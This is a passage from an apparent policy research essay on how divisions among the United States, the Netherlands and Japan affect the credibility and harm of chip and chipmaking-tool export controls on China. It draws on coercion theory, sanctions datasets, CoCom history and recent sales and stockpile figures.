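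In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser questions both the evidence and the logic. Chamberlain reports that 55% of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but there were only 11 threats in the first period and eight in the second. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, Chamberlain credits the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972 with securing a peace agreement, but North Vietnam had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier. Counting the three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%, which is almost the same as the rate afterwards.

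Sechser objects that if force were really cheap, nothing would stop the United States from carrying out its threats, and its adversaries would know that. In Libya in 2011, the first steps were cheap, but decisive action would not have been. Muammar Gaddafi held out because the United States was unwilling to send ground troops, which President Obama had publicly ruled out. Sechser thinks American signals now show too clearly how much the country wants to avoid the costs of war. He also cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones make threats more credible because a state can sustain their use.

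Both writers are concerned with staying power, which matters a great deal for export controls. A ban is easy to announce but expensive to keep for ten years, while domestic firms lose revenue and foreign competitors grow. If Sechser is right, allies can make a ban more believable by sharing its cost, since each will find it easier to persevere. Chamberlain's theory implies that sharing the cost makes a ban less believable, because burden-sharing with allies is one of the things she thinks have made American force cheap. Sechser's argument is stronger for a long embargo, because the target's main hope is that the sender will tire of it. But who pays still matters, because an ally that gives up large sales shows more resolve than one that bans something its firms hardly sold to China.

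### Three places where a threat can fail

The earlier formula for compliance helps to keep these effects apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature. H is still the size of the harm and p the chance of it after a refusal. Let V, in place of C, stand for the value of what the target must give up, and a, in place of 1 − r, for the chance that it suffers the harm even if it complies. The target complies if

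(p − a) × H > V.

Suppose V is 30, H is 100, p is 0.6 and a is 0.1. The left side is 50, which is more than 30, so the target complies. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| What changes | H | p | a | (p − a) × H | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Complies |
| Other suppliers replace half of what the sender withholds | 50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25 | Refuses |
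| The target doubts that the sender will act | 100 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 25 | Refuses |
| The target doubts that compliance will bring relief | 100 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 25 | Refuses |

The refusals in the last three rows would look the same to an observer, but each calls for a different remedy. Closing gaps between the allies' control lists raises H, costly signals raise p, and only a believable promise of restraint lowers a. A sender that misdiagnoses the problem can waste its effort or make the problem worse. For example, if a show of toughness raises p and a by the same amount, the target's calculation does not change.

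Smaller weaknesses can also add up. If H falls to 80, p falls to 0.5 and a rises to 0.15, the left side is 28 and the target refuses, although none of these changes alone would make it refuse.

The model treats the coalition as a single sender, so it misses that a target can doubt some members more than others. China might be quite sure that the United States would act but unsure whether the Netherlands would. It would then expect some harm but be unsure how much. Public arguments among allies are often about how much harm a threatened action would do, even when they seem to be about whether the threat is believable.

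### How division can weaken a threat

Cohesion is the degree to which allies agree on a threat and would all carry it out. Thomas Christensen's *Worse Than a Monolith* (2011), a study of Cold War alliances in Asia, is the fullest argument that a lack of cohesion makes coercion harder. Divisions among one's enemies are welcome in an all-out war, but in coercive diplomacy they can be dangerous for both sides, because a badly coordinated alliance sends confused signals about its strength, resolve and intentions, which lead its adversary to misjudge it.

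The Korean War is one of Christensen's main cases. In October 1950, as American-led forces drove the North Korean army back, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington dismissed the warning, which Christensen blames partly on poor coordination between Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang. A better organised alliance could have moved Chinese troops into North Korea earlier, showing the Americans that advancing would mean fighting China. Instead, the troops entered in secret after the crossing, and China and the United States fought for almost three years.

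American alliances in Asia were also still taking shape. In January 1950 the United States left South Korea and Taiwan outside its announced defence line, yet in June it sent its navy into the Taiwan Strait. This reversal gave Beijing less reason to believe that American forces approaching its border meant China no harm. In the model, poor coordination lowered p for the Chinese threat and raised a for the American one.

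If the same thing happened with chips, the allies might be ready to cut China off and still fail to deter it. Officials in Beijing would see the mismatched control lists and the arguments over servicing, wrongly conclude that the Dutch or Japanese would stay out, and act on that belief.

Part of Christensen's argument does not apply to the chip allies, however. He argues that rivalry between Moscow and Beijing made the communist camp more aggressive than a single bloc would have been, because each backed North Vietnam to prove its revolutionary credentials. The chip allies compete for sales to the country they are trying to restrict, so their rivalry tends to make them less aggressive.

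### What unity costs

A divided coalition can try to agree on a common threat, but partners want something in return. Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* treats military cooperation as a transaction in which the leading state must compensate its partners for the burdens of joining, with money, a share of the gains or a say in strategy. The American exemption that lets Japan and the Netherlands license their own exports looks like compensation of this kind.

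Giving a partner a say in strategy can make a coalition's leader appear less resolved. Wolford, in *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, describes a leader who wants to convince an opponent that it will fight, but also wants to keep a partner that will leave if the war is too costly. Preparing an invasion would convince the opponent but scare off the partner. The leader therefore prepares a bombing campaign, the opponent concludes that the leader isn't serious, and a war follows that the leader could have avoided by acting alone. Wolford's cases include the 1999 Kosovo War. As the bombing began, President Clinton said that he did not intend to send troops to fight there.

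This happens mainly when the target is weak. *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014) argues that the partner has a more useful effect when the target is strong. A leader who is unwilling to fight avoids bluffing, because a bluff that looked like preparation for a terrible war would lose the partner's support. A leader who is willing to fight can prove it by giving up that support. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* finds a similar pattern among states that want the approval of outsiders. Its model implies that the prospect of mild opposition discourages bluffing, while the prospect of serious opposition can lead a state to hide a real willingness to fight.

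Wolford's figures show that coalitions have formed on at least one side in about a quarter of international crises since the Second World War, and that their crises escalate more often than those of states acting alone. Greater military power does not fully explain the difference. States may also seek partners for the crises they expect to be hardest, so the comparison is weak evidence of how those crises would have gone without partners, and it does not establish whether coalitions do better or worse on balance.

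In January 2023 the United States accepted Dutch and Japanese controls narrower than its own to secure both countries' participation. A Chinese official could have read this as a lack of American resolve or as a concession to keep partners, and the published rules would have looked the same either way. The American decision to act alone in October 2022 was easier to interpret. In Wolford's model, a leader that gives up allied support shows that it is serious. But the United States attached no demand to the controls, so its decision showed only how much it wanted to deny China the technology.

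Christensen is worried about alliances that confuse the target because they have not agreed on what to say, while Wolford is worried about alliances that mislead it by agreeing on something milder than the leader would do. More consultation would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

### When an ally's words carry information

Allies also make their own statements, which sometimes contradict the leader's. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, explains why a third country's statements can be informative even when they are private and making them has no direct downside. His model has a target, a weaker state in dispute with it (the protégé), and a third party that may or may not be willing to fight for the protégé. If the third party promises support, the protégé becomes bolder and demands more. That makes conflict more likely, and the third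 party may then have to fight or watch the protégé lose. A third party that would not fight therefore has good reason to avoid the promise, so making it gives the target some evidence that the third party would fight.

Trager applies this to Taiwan. If the United States openly backed Taiwanese independence, Taiwan would probably take more steps towards it and China would be more likely to attack. Chinese officials would therefore be right to take even a private American statement of support for independence seriously.

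The mechanism works only under fairly narrow conditions. The third party must prefer the existing situation to a war that the protégé fights alone, or it would encourage the protégé regardless. It must be strong enough to embolden the protégé, but not so strong that the target would always give in, because then its promise would carry no risk. The target's resolve must also be uncertain. The third party's word is reliable only if the chance that the target is highly resolved is between about 38% and 67%, given Trager's illustrative values and a one-in-five chance that the protégé would win alone. Below that range, an insincere third party would gamble on the target backing down, while above it even a sincere one would keep silent because the risk of war would be too high.

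Trager models promises of support, but the same reasoning helps to interpret an ally's public dissent. Suppose a Dutch minister says the Netherlands would not join a cut-off of servicing. If China believed this and became bolder, a Dutch government that secretly intended to join would face a crisis it could have helped to prevent. That risk gives the Dutch government a reason not to make the statement unless it is true, so China should give it some weight.

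Other incentives make the same statement less informative. Dissent may please ASML, protect Dutch firms from Chinese retaliation or win concessions from Washington. Even a government that would eventually join can get these benefits by objecting now. The Dutch government has previously let ASML's licence for an EUV machine lapse without announcing it. China would probably learn more from which licences the government grants than from what its ministers say.

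An ally's promise of support is informative if it leads the United States to make a bolder threat, which the ally might then have to help carry out. The San Francisco Declaration is hardly informative by this standard, because it gives Washington little extra confidence to make threats.

### What must hold for trade controls

Nearly all of these findings come from studies of war or the threat of it. Fearon and Trager model disputes that may end in fighting, and Chamberlain, Christensen, and Post and Sechser draw on military crises. Quek's participants read about a threat of war over territory. Wolford explicitly limits his study to states that threaten force together in a particular crisis, leaving out standing alliances and purely diplomatic support. Whether the theory applies to export controls depends on several assumptions that are more likely to hold in war than in trade.

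The most important assumption is that the sender would rather have compliance than carry out the threat. This is usually a fair assumption in war, because fighting is destructive for both sides. But a government that restricts chips may want the restriction for its own sake. Its willingness to lose sales then shows how much it wants China to have fewer chips, but not whether it would lift the restriction if China complied. The same costly signal raises both p and a.

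The costs must also be visible to the target and matter to the people who decide. Losses from forgone exports fall first on companies. A government that cares little about Nvidia's revenue can give up much of it without showing much resolve. Company lobbying makes the losses easy to see, but it also reveals to the target where the pressure to back down will come from.

A partner that abandons an export coalition does more damage than one that abandons a military coalition. A country that withdraws its troops usually takes away only its own contribution, while a toolmaking country that resumes exports can also supply what its allies are still withholding, to the extent that its firms make similar machines. Division should therefore matter more in trade than in war, mostly through H. If Post and Sechser are right that military signals work by changing the balance on the ground, that is another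 reason to look at H first.

Export controls last years, whereas a military crisis may last weeks, so China has time to prepare and to watch what each ally actually licenses, and it depends less on interpreting speeches. The Chinese stockpiling of 2023 suggests that firms believed the Japanese and Dutch announcements, and it shows how a higher p can lead to a lower H.

### Predictions to test

The theory yields several predictions about chip controls and the alliances behind them, and they do not all point the same way:

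1. If division works mainly through the size of the harm, targets should hold out longer when another supplier replaces what they have lost, even if they never doubted the leading sender. Statistical studies of sanctions bear directly on this.
2. If division works through the chance of being cut off, Chinese firms should stockpile less and their government should take more risks after the allies quarrel in public. Continued stockpiling would suggest that they still expect a cut-off.
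3. If unity has the price that Wolford describes, the need to keep more partners should produce milder threats, and the target should treat mildness as weakness.
4. An ally that gives up substantial sales should change China's expectations more than one that signs a declaration. A small sacrifice should do little better than none.
5. If American sacrifices mainly reveal a wish to deny China technology, China should respond to them by building its own industry faster, and should show little interest in bargaining for relief.
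6. Allied disagreement could either help or hurt the promise of relief. If ending the harm requires every government to agree, one hard-line member can block it. If each government can lift its own controls, China may gain something by satisfying one of them, but it may also expect that ally to give way without any concession.

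## What past sanctions and Cold War controls show about allied unity

Economic sanctions resemble chip controls more closely than military crises do. With both, the sender loses trade, and firms in other countries can replace what it withholds. Governments have used sanctions often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of cases. Those researchers disagree mainly about whether sanctions by several countries work better than sanctions by one.

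### Why partners join, and why they drift away

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) compared about a hundred sanctions episodes since 1945 and found that other states cooperated more when the leading state had accepted high costs of its own and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. A leading state that would impose sanctions even if it had to act alone cannot win partners by threatening to drop the sanctions. It has to offer rewards or threaten penalties on other matters, and partners take those offers and threats more seriously when it is already losing trade.

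In the Falklands War of 1982, one of Martin's cases, the European Community banned imports from Argentina at Britain's request, although most members had no stake in the islands. They helped because Britain could make concessions in other Community negotiations, such as those over the budget. Even so, Italy and Ireland dropped out about a month later, when the ban came up for renewal.

If partners are this hard to recruit, the leader needs to know whether their cooperation makes sanctions more likely to succeed. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) notes that researchers had repeatedly tested the standard data, collected by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, and found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. He wondered whether the data measured cooperation badly, so he checked its ratings against trade statistics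 for 110 cases.

| Cooperation with the leading sender | Cases | Target's trade with the leader | Target's trade with all senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| Modest | 15 | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| Significant | 10 | 21.1% | 56.2% |

The ratings proved reliable. The strongest coalitions put three times as much of the target's trade at risk as a leader acting alone, but they were no more successful.

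Drezner considers three explanations for why sanctions by a coalition can fail. Leaders may look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, the allies may strike a bargain among themselves that leaves no room to compromise with the target, or the coalition may fall apart after it has formed. His results favour the third. Governments agree to take part and then face growing pressure at home to resume trade, so the target has a reason to wait. Coalitions without the backing of an international organisation did significantly worse than a single country acting alone.

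In his account, organisations help mostly by reassuring members in advance that the others will hold firm. They also give governments an excuse to resist domestic lobbies and a way to compensate the members that lose most. Punishing members that defect matters less.

Miers and Morgan's *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (2002) offers a different explanation for the same puzzle. Its spatial models represent each government's preferred outcome as a point in a space with one dimension per issue. Suppose two senders demand that a target free political prisoners and open its markets, and each cares mainly about a different demand. The target can split the coalition by satisfying one sender and giving the other little. This is harder when there is only one demand. An alliance that asked China for limits on AI development, restraint over Taiwan and better market access at once would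 give Beijing several ways to divide it.

### What changes when threats are counted

The older studies had a serious flaw, because the Hufbauer collection covered sanctions that governments had imposed. If a target gives in to a threat, the sender imposes no sanctions and the success goes unrecorded.

This can reverse a comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose coalitions and single senders each make 100 threats. Sixty of the coalitions' targets give in immediately, and eight of the other 40 give in after the coalitions impose sanctions. Only 20 of the single senders' targets give in immediately, and 24 of the other 80 give in after sanctions. Coalitions have then succeeded in 68 disputes and single senders in 44. But a researcher who saw only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20% for coalitions and 30% for single senders, and would conclude that allies are a hindrance.

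Researchers built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset to correct this. The current version, described in Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, has 1,412 cases. A case begins when one or more governments threaten or impose sanctions on a single target and demand a change in its behaviour. Coders used press reports to record the demand, the likely cost to each side and the outcome.

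In 40% of the cases, the sender made a threat and never imposed sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, senders succeeded in 576 cases, 262 of them at the threat stage. A study of imposed sanctions alone would miss almost half of these successes. It would also miss many failed threats, so including threats raises the success rate only from 37% of imposed sanctions to 41% of all cases. Leaving threats out is a larger danger in comparisons like the invented one above.

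Coalitions appear more successful when the data include threats of sanctions. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used the first version of TIES, covering 1971 to 2000, and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The result depended on the number of issues and on whether an institution was involved, as the spatial models predict. In the longer dataset, Morgan and colleagues report that the target gave in at least partly in 51% of multilateral cases and 31% of unilateral ones.

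That 20-point gap does not account for other differences between the two groups. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success by running a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only two factors reliably improved the odds for both threats and imposed sanctions: a high cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Having several senders did not systematically affect the odds.

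The two findings are compatible. Coalitions tend to impose higher costs on the target and often work through institutions, so once a regression accounts for both, the number of sanctioning countries explains little more. Allies seem to help when they add to those costs or belong to an institution that keeps them united, and otherwise their number matters little.

Bapat and colleagues also found that the cost to the sender had no systematic effect on success, which seems to contradict the idea that sacrifice makes a threat believable. But governments may accept high costs mainly in disputes that are hard to win anyway, which would hide any benefit. Martin's result concerned partners, who may respond to a leader's sacrifice even if the target does not. Bapat and colleagues also found a less reliable pattern in which threats to restrict exports tended to fail more often than other threats, which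 is discouraging for chip controls.

### Cost, uncertainty and public commitment

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) tested three explanations for why targets give in to threats: they fear the economic cost, they are fairly certain of the sender's resolve, or they expect the sender's voters to punish a leader who backs down. The study took the expected cost from the TIES dataset, which grades it as minor, major or severe. It measured uncertainty by counting the alliance links separating the sender from the target, assuming that closely connected governments know each other's intentions better. It used the sender's democracy score to measure how likely voters were to punish a leader for backing down.

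In 280 cases that ended without sanctions being imposed, cost predicted whether the threat succeeded, but alliance distance and democracy made no clear difference. Each step up the cost scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six, so one step would raise a one-in-four chance to about two in three. Compared with imposed sanctions, however, threats did relatively better when the two sides were closer in their alliances and when the sender was democratic. China has no defence pact with any of the chip allies, so by the alliance measure they would find it relatively hard to succeed with threats alone.

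Credibility may still matter. The same regressions include the sender's record of commitment in earlier sanctions, and the odds of success roughly doubled with each step up that three-point scale. The tests of uncertainty and public commitment are also indirect, and they use only the leading sender's alliances and democracy score. A public quarrel between Washington and The Hague would change neither measure, so the study does not test whether disunity makes a threat less believable.

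Two of the regressions by Walentek and colleagues suggest how partners help. When the total expected cost to the target is controlled for, a threat from several senders has odds of success only 1.3 times as high as a threat from one, a difference that could easily be chance. When the target's dependence on trade with the sender is used instead, the figure rises to 3.7 and is statistically significant, probably because total cost already includes what the partners would withhold and bilateral trade does not. This supports the prediction that unity works mainly by increasing the harm to the target, although the two regressions cover somewhat different cases.

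Another limitation of the sample is that it leaves out threats that the target defied and the sender then carried out, which were genuine but still failed. Bapat and colleagues count these as failures in their analysis of 664 threats, and they too find that a high cost to the target helps threats succeed.

### Which disputes attract coalitions

Counting threats does not remove every distortion, because governments choose when to form coalitions. Drezner gives the example of Iran, where the United States spent years gathering support for its sanctions. The sanctions restricted Iran's access to foreign capital and military technology, but Iran would not give way on what it regarded as a core matter of sovereignty. If leaders work hardest to find partners in disputes like this, coalitions will look less effective than they are.

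Allies may instead join most readily when the demand is modest, the target is weak and they have little trade to lose. Coalitions would then win many disputes that a single sender would have won anyway. Regressions can adjust for some of these differences, but nobody can observe the same dispute with and without allies. Western controls on the Soviet bloc are a useful case because the main governments and the target stayed the same for 40 years, while the extent to which the allies agreed varied.

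### CoCom: a narrow list and a veto

The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949. It had no treaty, and members applied its decisions under their own laws, much as allies do now with chip export controls. But CoCom decided by consensus, so any member could block the exception another needed to sell a listed item. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto one another's sales.

Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the target's whole economy. The allies supported a strategic embargo for four decades. They went along with something close to economic warfare only for a few years around the Korean War, and cut the control lists sharply in 1954. Under American law, countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet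 bloc could lose their aid, but successive presidents waived the penalty.

Allied controls on China also broke down. During the Korean War the allies restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain objected that China could get the extra items through the Soviet Union, and in 1957 it dropped the additional restrictions. Most other members soon followed, while the United States kept a much wider embargo alone for more than a decade. After the war the allies no longer agreed on how dangerous China was, and Britain's defection was enough to end the common policy.

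The exceptions procedure shows how much allied unity depended on US conduct. During the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and Mastanduno argues that this lack of discipline weakened the committee. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington stopped seeking exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union and persuaded the other members to do the same. The policy lasted until 1989. This fits Martin's finding that partners respond to a leader that accepts losses first.

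### The pipeline dispute of 1982

When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States blamed Moscow and wanted its allies to join in sanctions. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration first barred American companies from supplying equipment for it. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence, a precursor to the foreign direct product rule.

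European governments had not agreed to this and wanted the gas. Britain and France ordered firms to fulfil their contracts, and West Germany and Italy insisted that the contracts stood. Washington cut off several of the companies from American goods, but deliveries continued. Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, lost orders for pipelaying equipment to Komatsu of Japan.

The American position was weak partly because the United States had lifted its own grain embargo in 1981 and was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. It was asking Europeans to give up a major project while protecting American farmers. By Martin's reasoning, this made it hard for the administration to convince the allies that it would accept a long and expensive quarrel with them.

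President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, citing an agreement with the allies to review and strengthen their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Martial law was still in force in Poland, so Moscow had not met the American demand. It gained relief because the allies had fallen out. A target that expects such an outcome has strong reason to hold out, so allied division can undermine both a threat and the promise that sanctions will end only if the target complies.

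### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controls. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the companies described the machines to the licensing authorities as simpler models. In 1985 an employee of the Japanese trading firm that helped arrange the deal reported it to CoCom, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

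The affair became public in 1987 and caused an uproar in Congress. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, increased the penalties for illegal exports and expanded its enforcement staff. Norway also tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and on US government contracts with their parent companies. Congress had considered a much wider ban on Toshiba products, but American companies that depended on Toshiba's components lobbied against it.

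American pressure got results here, unlike in 1982. The most important difference is probably that Washington was asking Japan and Norway to enforce a rule they had already accepted, whereas in 1982 it had tried to impose a restriction that the Europeans rejected. The pipeline was also a large energy project backed by several governments, while the milling machines were one company's illegal sale. Toshiba had far more to lose in the American market than it could earn in the Soviet one. Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered more.

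Better enforcement also came too late to recover the machines. This is a bigger problem for denial than for coercion, because a coalition threatening future harm can still benefit from stricter enforcement after a leak. Norwegian investigators concluded that firms in other CoCom countries had made similar sales, so even a committee with agreed lists and a veto depended on how carefully each government checked its own exporters.

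### How far the evidence applies to chips

CoCom was mainly a system of denial. Its members did not offer to abolish it if Moscow met a particular demand, so its history is useful evidence about how allies hold together but provides little about whether targets give in. The TIES figures, by contrast, cover attempts to change a target's behaviour, so a ban like the one of October 2022, which came with no demand, fits their definition poorly. The 51% success rate for multilateral sanctions therefore cannot be used to predict whether chip controls will slow China's AI industry.

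The dataset also misses much successful deterrence. When a standing law threatens sanctions for a future act, Morgan and colleagues record a case only once a country breaks the law. If a threat to stop servicing China's chipmaking tools helped to prevent an attack on Taiwan, the dataset would not include it.

Most of the cases are unlike a long technology embargo against a large economy. China was the target in only 3.2% of them, about half were trade disputes, and about half of those with a known end date ended within a year. Coders graded harm by its economic cost, but a chip cut-off could do little damage to China's economy and still cripple its AI developers. The TIES data also end in 2005. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* extends to 2022 and distinguishes unilateral from multilateral sanctions, so it could be used to check whether the earlier results still hold.

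The allies have more leverage in chipmaking than in most trade. Drezner cites research suggesting that, for ordinary goods, those imposing sanctions need more than half of the world's productive capacity to affect the target's terms of trade. Few countries have that much for most products, but the Netherlands, Japan and the United States each exceed it for some chipmaking tools. A small coalition can therefore do serious harm, and it is easier to hold together than a worldwide embargo. But losing a member matters more, because some tools come from only one country.

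The studies agree most closely that institutions matter, and the chip allies are weakest there. CoCom gave its members a common list and a veto over exceptions, but it could not make them treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union once they disagreed about the danger. The chip allies have neither a common list nor a veto for their controls on China. If Drezner is right about backsliding, Beijing's best response to a joint cut-off would be to wait for the first government to start issuing licences again.

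## How gaps between allies change what a compute cut-off costs the target

Past sanctions suggest that the harm a target expects (H in the compliance formula) matters more than the number of governments threatening it. For a cut-off of chips and chipmaking tools, that harm depends on how many governments must act to stop supply and how much the target has already bought.

### One supplier or several

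The Netherlands can, on its own, keep all EUV lithography machines and nearly all immersion lithography machines out of China, because the Dutch company ASML makes them. This part of a cut-off would largely survive a dispute between the United States and Japan, but a change in Dutch policy could end it unless the United States blocked the machines under its foreign direct product rule.

American and Japanese firms compete to sell etching and deposition tools. Suppose Chinese factories need 100 etching tools a year and normally buy 50 from the United States, 30 from Japan and 20 from Chinese firms. If the United States stops selling and Japanese firms replace 60% of the lost American tools, the factories still get 80 a year.

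| | United States | Japan | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| United States stops, Japan fills 60% of the gap | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The target loses 20 tools under the American ban alone, and another 60 if Japan joins. Japan would achieve even less by acting alone. If American firms filled 60% of the gap that Japan left, the target's factories would still get 88 tools. Each country needs the other to do serious damage, but a country that stays out gains sales, and in this example Japan's sales would double.

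Real tools are harder to replace than you would expect from these numbers. American firms dominate conductor etching, so Japanese firms would have to multiply their output to replace them. Replacing the American share of dielectric etching would be much easier, because Japanese firms are already ahead there.

A complete cut-off is also less likely when several governments must act. Suppose three governments must all act and each decides independently. If each has a 0.9 chance of acting, the chance that all three do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If each has a 0.7 chance, it is 0.34. If only one country supplies the input, the chance stays at 0.9 or 0.7.

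Governments do not decide independently. The chance that all the allies stop selling could stay close to 0.7 if they reliably followed one leader, but it could fall below 0.34 if each were more tempted to sell once the others had stopped.

Doubt about whether one ally will join reduces the expected harm but does not eliminate it. In the etching example, a target that is sure the United States will act expects to lose 80 tools if Japan is certain to join, 62 if Japan's chance of joining is 0.7, and 38 if it is 0.3.

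### What toolmakers sold after the controls

Chinese companies had little trouble finding suppliers after 2022. They spent 66% more with the five big chip-equipment makers in 2024 than two years earlier, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reported that China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of ASML's. Much of this equipment was unrestricted, so the totals do not prove that Dutch and Japanese firms were replacing American sales.

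The committee's figures for companies on US government restriction lists are better evidence of backfilling. American toolmakers' sales to companies already on a list fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period, sales to such companies by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron.

Only part of this is strictly backfilling. No American firm makes the lithography machines that are ASML's main product, so most of ASML's sales did not replace American ones. But they made other tools more useful, because a factory has to print a pattern before it can use an etching machine. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms, whose sales to listed companies fell by about $1 billion. Tokyo Electron could have replaced much of that, but some of its $1.23 billion in sales was business it already had.

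Gaps in the American rules mattered too. Lam Research sold $900 million less to listed companies in 2024 than in 2023. But its sales to all companies the United States had listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer Chinese companies that were not yet listed were buying in place of the listed ones.

A gap between two control lists can let the target keep buying equipment, as China did with immersion lithography machines. China bought 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. When the Dutch restricted the best models, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, and orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Sales continued even after the Dutch added that model to their list in September 2024, because officials can still approve individual exports. Chinese factories bought about 89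 more in 2025, according to a think tank's estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

### Machines that are already in China

A sales ban stops new machines from arriving but leaves existing ones working. According to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a think tank, Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, including 270 NXT:1980i models, which can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts and that it is unclear how many of the machines are in use.

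Some of the chipmaking tools sold to China were probably still in storage. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had enough ASML machines for three years of planned expansion, according to Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik*. A new ban on lithography sales would therefore do those two firms little harm before 2029. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, perhaps partly because customers were well stocked.

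Withdrawing servicing reduces the stock itself, but slowly. Suppose a group of factories has a capacity of 100 and, without the manufacturers' support, loses a quarter of what remains each year. Capacity falls to 75 after one year and 56 after two. After three months it is still 93, so this threat would add little pressure in a crisis that lasted weeks. In a longer dispute, the gradual loss gives the allies time to fall out, but it also gives the target a reason to settle early, because the sender can resume servicing before most of the damage is done.

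The yearly loss of one quarter is an invented figure, and experts disagree widely about the true rate. ASML's machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). IO+ reports that output quality would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. Some experts think all the affected tools would stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that Chinese factories are unlikely to come to a halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them if the companies left.

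Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The laser in an immersion machine wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether either would have to stop deliveries if ASML did, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might eventually supply lasers instead. A servicing cut-off would therefore also need Japan's help, even though only ASML can build the machine. Chinese factories already use reverse-engineered and grey-market components to improve old scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

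### Memory and rented computing

A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out because every new AI chip uses some of it. Huawei's Ascend AI chips depended entirely on South Korean HBM in early 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Western newspapers had reported the planned American ban six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei time to stock up. Rhodium expected the stockpile to help Huawei meet its 2025 production targets but not to solve the problem for long.

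The ban has since been hard to get round. The United States bars all three main producers from selling HBM to China. In November 2026 no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT was reportedly making early production runs of HBM3E, a recent generation. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who manufactures it. HBM shows that an input with several suppliers can be cut off without full agreement among their governments, if one government can apply its law to all the suppliers.

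The allies weakened the restriction in one respect. Rhodium Group says that the Biden administration left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024 because partner governments asked it to. CXMT's share of world revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, grew from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to have about 15% of world DRAM capacity by 2028. If CXMT learns to make good HBM at that scale, a South Korean cut-off will lose most of its effect.

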